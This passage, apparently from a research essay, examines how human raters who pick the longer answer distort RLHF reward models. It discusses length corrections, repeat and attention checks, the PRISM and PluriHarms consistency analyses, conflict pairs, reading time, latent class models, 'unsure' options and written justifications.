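Even without side effects, a length correction can't recover what an inattentive rater would have thought after reading the answers. A rater who chooses only by length ignores the answers' content, so once the correction accounts for length, those choices contain no information about quality.

In the earlier example with 20% length-followers, a perfect correction would reduce the length weight from 0.43 to zero but leave the quality weight at 0.81. The developer could rescale the scores to bring that weight back to 1.0, but a fifth of the labels would still have contributed nothing to the estimate of quality, making it less precise than if every rater had read the answers.

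The loss is greater when length-followers judge all the pairs on some topic. Suppose they judge every pair about drug doses, and in one pair the longer answer recommends a dangerous amount. The uncorrected reward model scores that answer 2.94 higher than the safe one. After the correction, the two answers score the same. This is an improvement, but an attentive, knowledgeable rater would have strongly preferred the safe answer. In practice, the neural network would score the pair using whatever it had learned from other topics, which might include a preference for the more confident answer.

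Setting the length weight to zero also removes honest preferences. Suppose attentive raters give length a weight of 0.2 because they want detail, and raters who just pick the longer answer push the fitted weight up to 0.6. A weight of zero discards the attentive raters' preference along with the others' shortcut. The right weight would be 0.2, but the developer can't identify that number from the choices alone. To find it, and to learn which drug dose is safe, the developer needs judgments from people who have read the answers.

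## Detecting and reducing shortcut answers

Showing raters some pairs twice and dropping those who often change their answers is meant to catch careless raters, but it can remove attentive ones and keep those who follow a shortcut. The attentive rater in the reward-margin calculation picks the better answer 73.1% of the time. If second judgments don't depend on the first, this rater makes the same choice on 61% of repeated pairs (0.731² + 0.269²), while the rater who picks the longer answer 95% of the time does so on about 90%. A 70% cutoff would therefore remove only the attentive rater.

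Collecting more repeated pairs makes the cutoff more likely to exclude the attentive rater. That rater has a 27% chance of reaching the cutoff with 20 repeated pairs, but less than a 5% chance with 100. The rater who chooses by length passes almost every time in both cases.

An agreement rate as low as 61% is realistic. The ten people who repeated their judgments for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* agreed with themselves 68% of the time, so as a group they would have just missed the cutoff.

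### Other tests that a length rule passes

Swapping the two answers' positions catches raters who always click on one side, but not those who always pick the longer answer. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes checking whether a rater's choices go in a circle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, instead of repeating comparisons. Raters who always pick the longer answer pass this check too, because if A is longer than B and B is longer than C, A must be longer than C.

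The table assumes three answers whose quality differs by equal steps, each worth a reward margin of 1.

| Rater | Same choice on a plain repeat | Same choice after a swap | No circle among three answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 61% | 61% | 87% |
| Picks the longer answer, with 5% slips | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| Always clicks the left-hand answer | 100% | 0% | 75% |

Attention checks have a different weakness, because passing a typical one requires only giving the response specified in the item. This shows that the rater read that item, but not how they judge the others. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) describes a project that labeled German comments on TikTok. One candidate passed the checks but barely agreed with anyone else about whether comments portrayed immigrants negatively (0.13, where 0 is chance). The researchers excluded this person, although low agreement could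 also come from a misunderstanding or an unusual opinion.

Raters can pass some checks by giving a default answer. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), where people rated AI-generated images, the expected answer on the check items was "Not at all harmful". Someone who gave that answer to everything would pass, so the project separately flagged raters who chose it very often. Similarly, if a check pairs a good answer with nonsense and the good answer is always longer, a rater can pass by always picking the longer one.

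Stricter checks can also reject good raters. *CounterCount* (2026), which had people count things in images, estimates that requiring a perfect score would have wrongly rejected about a fifth of its excellent annotators for a single error in eight trials. By contrast, *Real-World Summarization* (2025) used a check that was meant to be simple and visible, but only 24% of its crowd workers passed. Two language models passed it, so a rater who pasted the task into a chatbot might have passed.

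### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, make a detailed case for checking consistency. They argue that developers should find out whether ratings reflect preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They analyzed two public datasets with scores on a scale of about 100 points. In PRISM, people scored how much they liked a chatbot's answers. In the other, from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people scored the harmfulness of 150 requests to a chatbot.

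Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find similar requests that the same person had rated. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median rater's own rate of inconsistency | 56.4% | 36.7% |

The PRISM figures are hard to interpret. An appendix reports that 54.9% of a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs were inconsistent at the same similarity threshold, which fits the median rater's rate far better than 19.9% does. Raters were also scoring answers rather than requests, and although 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical requests, only 65 had identical answers. In the 71 pairs with different answers, the rater may have had a good reason to give different scores.

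In 44 cases, the same person scored the same answer from the same model differently. One rater gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a non-attitude, a response from someone with no real preference, and put 25 of the 44 cases in this category. They classified 14 as preferences people constructed on the spot, four as measurement artifacts and one as a real but unsettled view. In one artifact, a rater gave 47 and then 1 to an answer that merely repeated the user's question, which suggests they hadn't read it the first time.

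Inattention could explain many more cases than those four. An inattentive rater might also give a greeting any score. The classification relies on the content and the scores, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't observe what people were thinking.

PluriHarms had no exact repeats, so it compared scores for reworded requests instead. Across three pairs of requests judged equivalent, 16.7% of raters' paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. However, a single researcher decided which requests were equivalent.

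### Why consistent raters gave higher harm scores

Ghafouri and colleagues split the PluriHarms raters into two halves by consistency. The more consistent half rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average. They report that filtering out inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict, harmful or not, on 18.6% of requests.

The appendix gives smaller numbers. It describes repeatedly drawing five raters per request and taking the majority verdict. Compared with drawing from all raters, the verdict changed on 17 requests when the five came from the more consistent half and on 11 when they came from the less consistent half. If the total is all 150 requests, 17 is 11.3% and the two counts together are 18.7%. The combined percentage is close to the headline figure, but the paper doesn't say that it added the counts.

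Verdicts are also unusually easy to change in this dataset because Li, Mire and colleagues chose borderline material, with 64% of the requests written to fall in the middle of the harm scale. A changed verdict isn't necessarily better, and Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether this kind of filtering improves a reward model.

One possible explanation for the 13-point gap is that some "consistent" raters simply answered near the top of the scale every time. The way the paper measures consistency makes this unlikely. For each rater and each theme, such as child harm or privacy, it computes

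inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / expected variance of equally many of their scores picked at random

Someone who scores everything between 90 and 100 has a small variance in both places, so their ratio is about 1. Most raters were below 1, so this person would probably be in the less consistent half. The three plainly harmless control requests in PluriHarms averaged 6.6 points, so at most about seven of the 100 raters could have been scoring such requests at 95.

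A different shortcut, scoring requests by theme alone, could produce the gap. Suppose half the requests in every theme are mild and half are dangerous. One rater reads every request and gives the mild ones 25 and the dangerous ones 95. Their scores vary as much within a theme as they do overall, so the ratio of within-theme to overall variation is about 1. Another rater gives 95 to anything that mentions an alarming theme and 25 to everything else. Their scores don't vary within a theme, so their ratio is 0, which counts as perfect consistency. If most themes sound alarming, this rater's average harm score will also be higher than the first rater's.

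Nobody has tested whether PluriHarms raters judged requests by topic instead of reading them closely. A low ratio may partly reflect this shortcut, because the requests within a theme were supposed to differ in how harmful they were. But people with firm, sincere objections to certain topics would also get low ratios.

### The reply on inattention

Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that the inconsistencies they report come mainly from low effort. They reply that the inconsistencies persist among people who passed attention checks and answered clear-cut items consistently, and that the inconsistencies depend on wording and type of content.

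This is a reasonable argument that inattention is not the whole explanation, but inattention could still be a large part of it. PluriHarms included three attention checks among its 150 requests and excluded the eight people who failed any of them. If each check asked for a score between 40 and 60, someone who read half the items and moved the slider at random on the rest would still pass all three about 22% of the time. People can also judge clear-cut items correctly at a glance.

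A link between ratings and the wording or content of the material does not rule out low effort. Raters may pay less attention to greetings than to moral questions, and a rater who skims for alarming words would be very sensitive to wording.

The paper recommends repeating items, rewording them, and swapping the order of the answers, but a rater who always chooses by length would pass all three checks unless the rewording changed which answer is longer. The paper does accept that consistency is necessary but not sufficient for validity, and gives the example of a rater who consistently applies their own idea of "helpful".

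### Pairs that separate a shortcut from a preference

A more useful test has to use pairs where the shortcut and the rater's preference favor different answers. The table compares three raters. The first is attentive and indifferent to length. The second is equally attentive but likes useful detail, which adds 0.5 to the margin in favor of a longer answer. The third picks the longer answer 95% of the time. The usual quality gap is a margin of 1, and the "clearly worse" answer in the last row is worse by 4.

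| Pair | What to count | Indifferent to length | Likes detail | Picks the longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better answer is longer | Picks the better one | 73% | 82% | 95% |
| Better answer is shorter | Picks the better one | 73% | 62% | 5% |
| Answers are equally long | Picks the better one | 73% | 73% | 50% |
| Same answer twice, one copy padded with irrelevant text | Picks the padded copy | 50% or less | 50% or less | 95% |
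| Longer answer is clearly worse | Picks the better one | 98% | 97% | 5% |

When the better answer is longer, the length-follower looks like the best rater of the three. Pairs in which the better answer is shorter reverse this. *JudgmentBench* (2026) tested human annotators on such pairs. Its better outputs tended to be longer, so the researchers regenerated the worse ones to reverse which was longer, and returning annotators judged 300 of the new pairs. The researchers estimated that length accounted for about 66% of the above-chance preference for the better outputs. If annotators had originally picked the better output 80% of the time, for example, length would account for about 20 of the 30 points above chance.

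The researchers warn that this isn't necessarily bias, because length and quality may be inherently linked. Regenerating an output can also change more than its length. For example, a longer version of a weak answer may add something useful.

Raters can also fail conflict pairs through lack of knowledge rather than low effort, so it helps to use mistakes that any attentive reader would notice, such as an answer to a different question.

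When both responses in a pair are the same length, raters who judge by length have to guess or do some reading. But they might switch to another cue, such as headings or a confident tone, and they will look attentive if that cue happens to go with quality. An attentive rater may also score near 50% on these pairs if the subject is too hard.

Adding irrelevant padding to answers is probably the best way to distinguish raters who want detail from raters who just pick the longer answer, since filler adds no useful detail. The padded math answers that Fein and colleagues used on reward models could be a starting point for testing people. The padding has to be subtle enough that a hurried rater doesn't notice it at a glance, and the test doesn't detect shortcuts based on tone.

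The fastest way to detect raters who simply pick the longer answer is to show them pairs in which the longer answer is clearly worse. If raters had to get at least four out of five such pairs right, more than 99% of attentive raters would pass and almost none of those who pick by length would. This test misses raters who read both answers and use length only to settle close calls. Detecting them takes many close pairs, because a single choice reveals little.

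These tests needn't cost more than repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues give an example in which five people each label 2,000 items at 50 cents per item, and repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. The same money would pay for 100 test pairs per rater, though someone would still have to write the pairs and check that the "worse" answer is worse.

### What reading time can show

Records of how raters read provide evidence about effort that their choices don't. If someone judges two 200-word answers in five seconds, they can't have read both. Response time was the best single detector of careless people in the experiments by Goldammer and colleagues. Very short times are therefore a good reason to look more closely at a rater.

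Longer reading times are ambiguous, since slower readers agreed with others slightly less often in the study by de Langis and colleagues. Raters in that study who reread something agreed with others more often, but those who went back and forth between the two answers agreed less often. Rereading may be a sign of care, and raters may go back and forth because the two answers are close in quality.

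De Langis and colleagues suggest asking a comprehension question about the later part of the answers. This would show whether raters had read that part, but not whether it influenced their choice, since they could answer correctly and still choose based on length. Recorded time can also overstate reading time, because the timer keeps running when a rater leaves the screen.

### Inferring each rater's rule

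With enough choices from each rater, an analyst can estimate how much weight that rater gives to response length. *Skewed Score* (2025) does this for AI judges, using simulated data. Its model gives each judge a separate length term and estimates how much the judges vary. The same approach should work for people if the dataset records who made each choice.

Latent class models do something similar with groups. They assume that the sample contains a few hidden groups with different rules, then estimate each person's probability of belonging to each one. Suppose a fifth of raters pick the longer answer 95% of the time and everyone else picks it half the time. After 12 choices, the probabilities are:

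| Times a rater picked the longer answer | Probability that they are a length-follower |
|---|---|
| 9 of 12 | 7% |
| 10 of 12 | 61% |
| 11 of 12 | 97% |

The change from "probably not" to "almost certainly" takes only two choices, and where it happens depends on the assumed groups. *Strong Preferences or Simplifying Heuristics?* (MacDonald, Gonzalez Sepulveda and colleagues, 2025) found something similar in a health survey with 12 choices per person. A respondent had to follow one feature on eight to ten choices, depending on the feature, to have a 50% probability of belonging to the group that chose by that feature. The paper concludes that a single cutoff may not be adequate.

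Shortcuts can change a survey's conclusions. *Exploring heuristics and assessing their impact in discrete choice experiments* (2026) used interviews to identify likely shortcuts, then reanalyzed three health studies. Up to 22% of respondents probably used one. In a study of antibiotics, accounting for a group that looked only at the risk of side effects raised the estimate of respondents' average willingness to pay for a drug that contributes less to antibiotic resistance by €15.63 per treatment.

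But the analyst names the groups. The model will put raters who read everything and sincerely prefer the longer answer in the same group as raters who choose by length alone. Johnson (2023), in a comment on the article *Taking the Shortcut*, says that researchers still lack good methods for telling inattentive shortcuts from those that reflect well-defined preferences. A person may choose by one feature because the survey never offered enough of any other feature to change their choice. A wider range of options could then reveal a willingness to trade that feature for others.

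Comparisons in which the longer answer is clearly worse can help detect raters who choose by length. If a rater picks the longer answer even when it gives dangerous advice, a preference for detail doesn't plausibly explain the choice.

### The cost of deleting people with strong preferences

MacDonald and colleagues asked people to explain their suspicious answers. Of 201 respondents, 34 failed at least one survey check. Between 38% and 42% of them gave reasons other than ignoring features or using a simplifying rule. If those percentages apply to all 34, a strict filter would have removed about 13 or 14 people who may have had a good reason for their choices.

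Respondents' explanations after the fact suggest that a failed check should be investigated, but they aren't proof, because a careless person can invent a respectable reason. MacDonald and colleagues also recommend following up, while noting that the extra questions add to respondents' work.

An example with similar proportions shows what deletion could do to AI preference data. Suppose 17 of 100 raters pick the longer answer 95% of the time, and seven of those 17 have read the answers and sincerely prefer the longer one. The other 83 raters favor neither longer nor shorter answers.

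| Whose choices the developer keeps | Share choosing the longer answer |
|---|---|
| Everyone's | 57.7% |
| Everyone's except the ten shortcut users' | 53.5% |
| Only those of the 83 with no leaning | 50.0% |

Deleting all 17 isn't automatically safer than keeping everyone, because it understates the real preference for length by about four percentage points, roughly as much as keeping everyone overstates it.

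Other survey researchers have avoided deleting people too quickly. In *Applying discrete choice modelling in a priority setting*, a study of primary care, researchers counted a preference as dominant only if the person always chose by one feature and had also ranked that feature as the most important. They then ran the analysis with and without these people. In *Preferences for working in rural clinics among trainee health professionals in Uganda*, 3% to 8% of students in each profession chose a job that was worse than the alternative by the researchers' standards. The researchers kept these students in the analysis because their answers might reflect legitimate rules for choosing.

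A developer could likewise ask raters how much length matters to them and compare their replies with their choices. A rater who says length is unimportant but picks the longer answer 95% of the time deserves a closer look. Training the reward model with and without the suspicious raters' data would also be sensible. If the results barely differ, there is little reason to remove that data.

### Shorter sessions and easier comparisons

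Shorter sessions should help if shortcuts build up with fatigue, but the evidence is mixed. Noise rose slightly over fifteen choices in the survey by Bansback and colleagues, while the crowd workers Hata and colleagues studied stayed accurate for months. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), which compared preference ratings for text and audio, reports that longer sessions were more efficient and didn't reduce data quality. However, that study focused mainly on the reliability and consistency of ratings, which shortcuts can raise.

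If raters settle on a rule in the first few minutes, shortening the session won't stop them from using it. A developer could test whether this happens by randomly assigning session lengths and placing conflict pairs at both the start and the end of each session.

The evidence for making comparisons easier is somewhat better. In both the end-of-life survey and Banavar and Bansak's experiment, fewer people relied on a single feature when the choices required less trading off. Raters of AI answers could compare texts of similar length or judge one quality at a time. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend replacing "helpful" with narrower questions, such as whether an answer is accurate, complete and clearly written.

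Narrower questions may not make raters read the answers, though. A rater can decide that the longer answer looks better and mark it as the winner on every question. Using only easy pairs would also leave out many of the cases where the developer most needs human judgment.

Johnson thinks giving people a reason to try could matter even more than reducing the burden. Many people reasonably decide a survey isn't worth careful thought, but patients often take care over questions about their own disease because they want treatments to improve. Raters who judge answers for strangers have less reason to take care. Money alone may not fix this. *Real-World Summarization* spent almost £800 on annotation, screened its workers, ran several pilots and offered a bonus for passing the attention check, but only 24% passed.

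### An "unsure" option

When raters can't decide but have to pick a winner, length is a convenient tiebreaker. Johnson describes a study in which people who had declined two vaccines were then made to choose one, and all of them picked the cheaper one. This was a sensible response to having to buy something they didn't want, though it looks like a price shortcut. The researchers learned nothing from these choices about how people weighed the vaccines' other features.

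*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) argues that forced choices can distort what a model learns about a person's priorities if the person resolves their indecision in a way the model doesn't account for. Forced choices also hide the difference between someone who finds two options equally good and someone who is torn between them. A rating screen could offer separate buttons for "equally good", "each is better in a different way" and "I can't judge this".

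The main worry about "tie" and "don't know" options is that they invite satisficing, since answering "don't know" is one of the low-effort strategies in Krosnick's theory. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), people compared works for aesthetic quality, and individual annotators declared ties in 0% to 25.7% of pairs. Annotators who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus, and the paper suggests that too many ties obscure real differences in quality. But an honest tie on a close pair would also lower an annotator's agreement with a group that mostly picked winners.

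A lazy "unsure" probably does less harm than a lazy choice. If the length-followers in the earlier mix clicked "unsure" on every pair, the developer would lose a fifth of the labels, but the length weight would fall from 0.43 to zero and the quality weight would return to 1.0. If they clicked it only on difficult pairs, too few of those pairs would remain in the data.

Raters who always choose by length have no reason to use an option not to pick a winner, since they nearly always know which answer is longer. The option is more likely to help people who read both answers and use length to break ties. It also shouldn't become the quickest way to earn money. Ghafouri and colleagues advise tracking how often raters use it without penalizing them. Including a few pairs with an obvious winner would reveal anyone who clicks it without reading.

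### Written reasons

Asking annotators to explain their choices slows them down and gives reviewers something to check. The project behind *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* had auditors grade written justifications as high, medium or low in quality. It removed more than 350 annotators who failed several quality or performance checks. This suggests that reviewers can find poor work, but it doesn't show whether the remaining annotators relied less on response length.

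Written reasons can also help prevent careful raters from being wrongly removed. In *Whose View of Safety?*, reviewers flagged raters who left fewer than two comments, but they could keep a rater flagged by another check if that rater's comments were substantive.

Raters can easily fake a general reason for their choice, and requiring one for every pair would add to the workload that may have led them to take shortcuts. It may work better to ask for something specific on a random sample of pairs, such as the most serious error in the rejected answer and the sentence where it occurs. Raters who had chosen by length would then have to read the rejected answer or have a chatbot read it.
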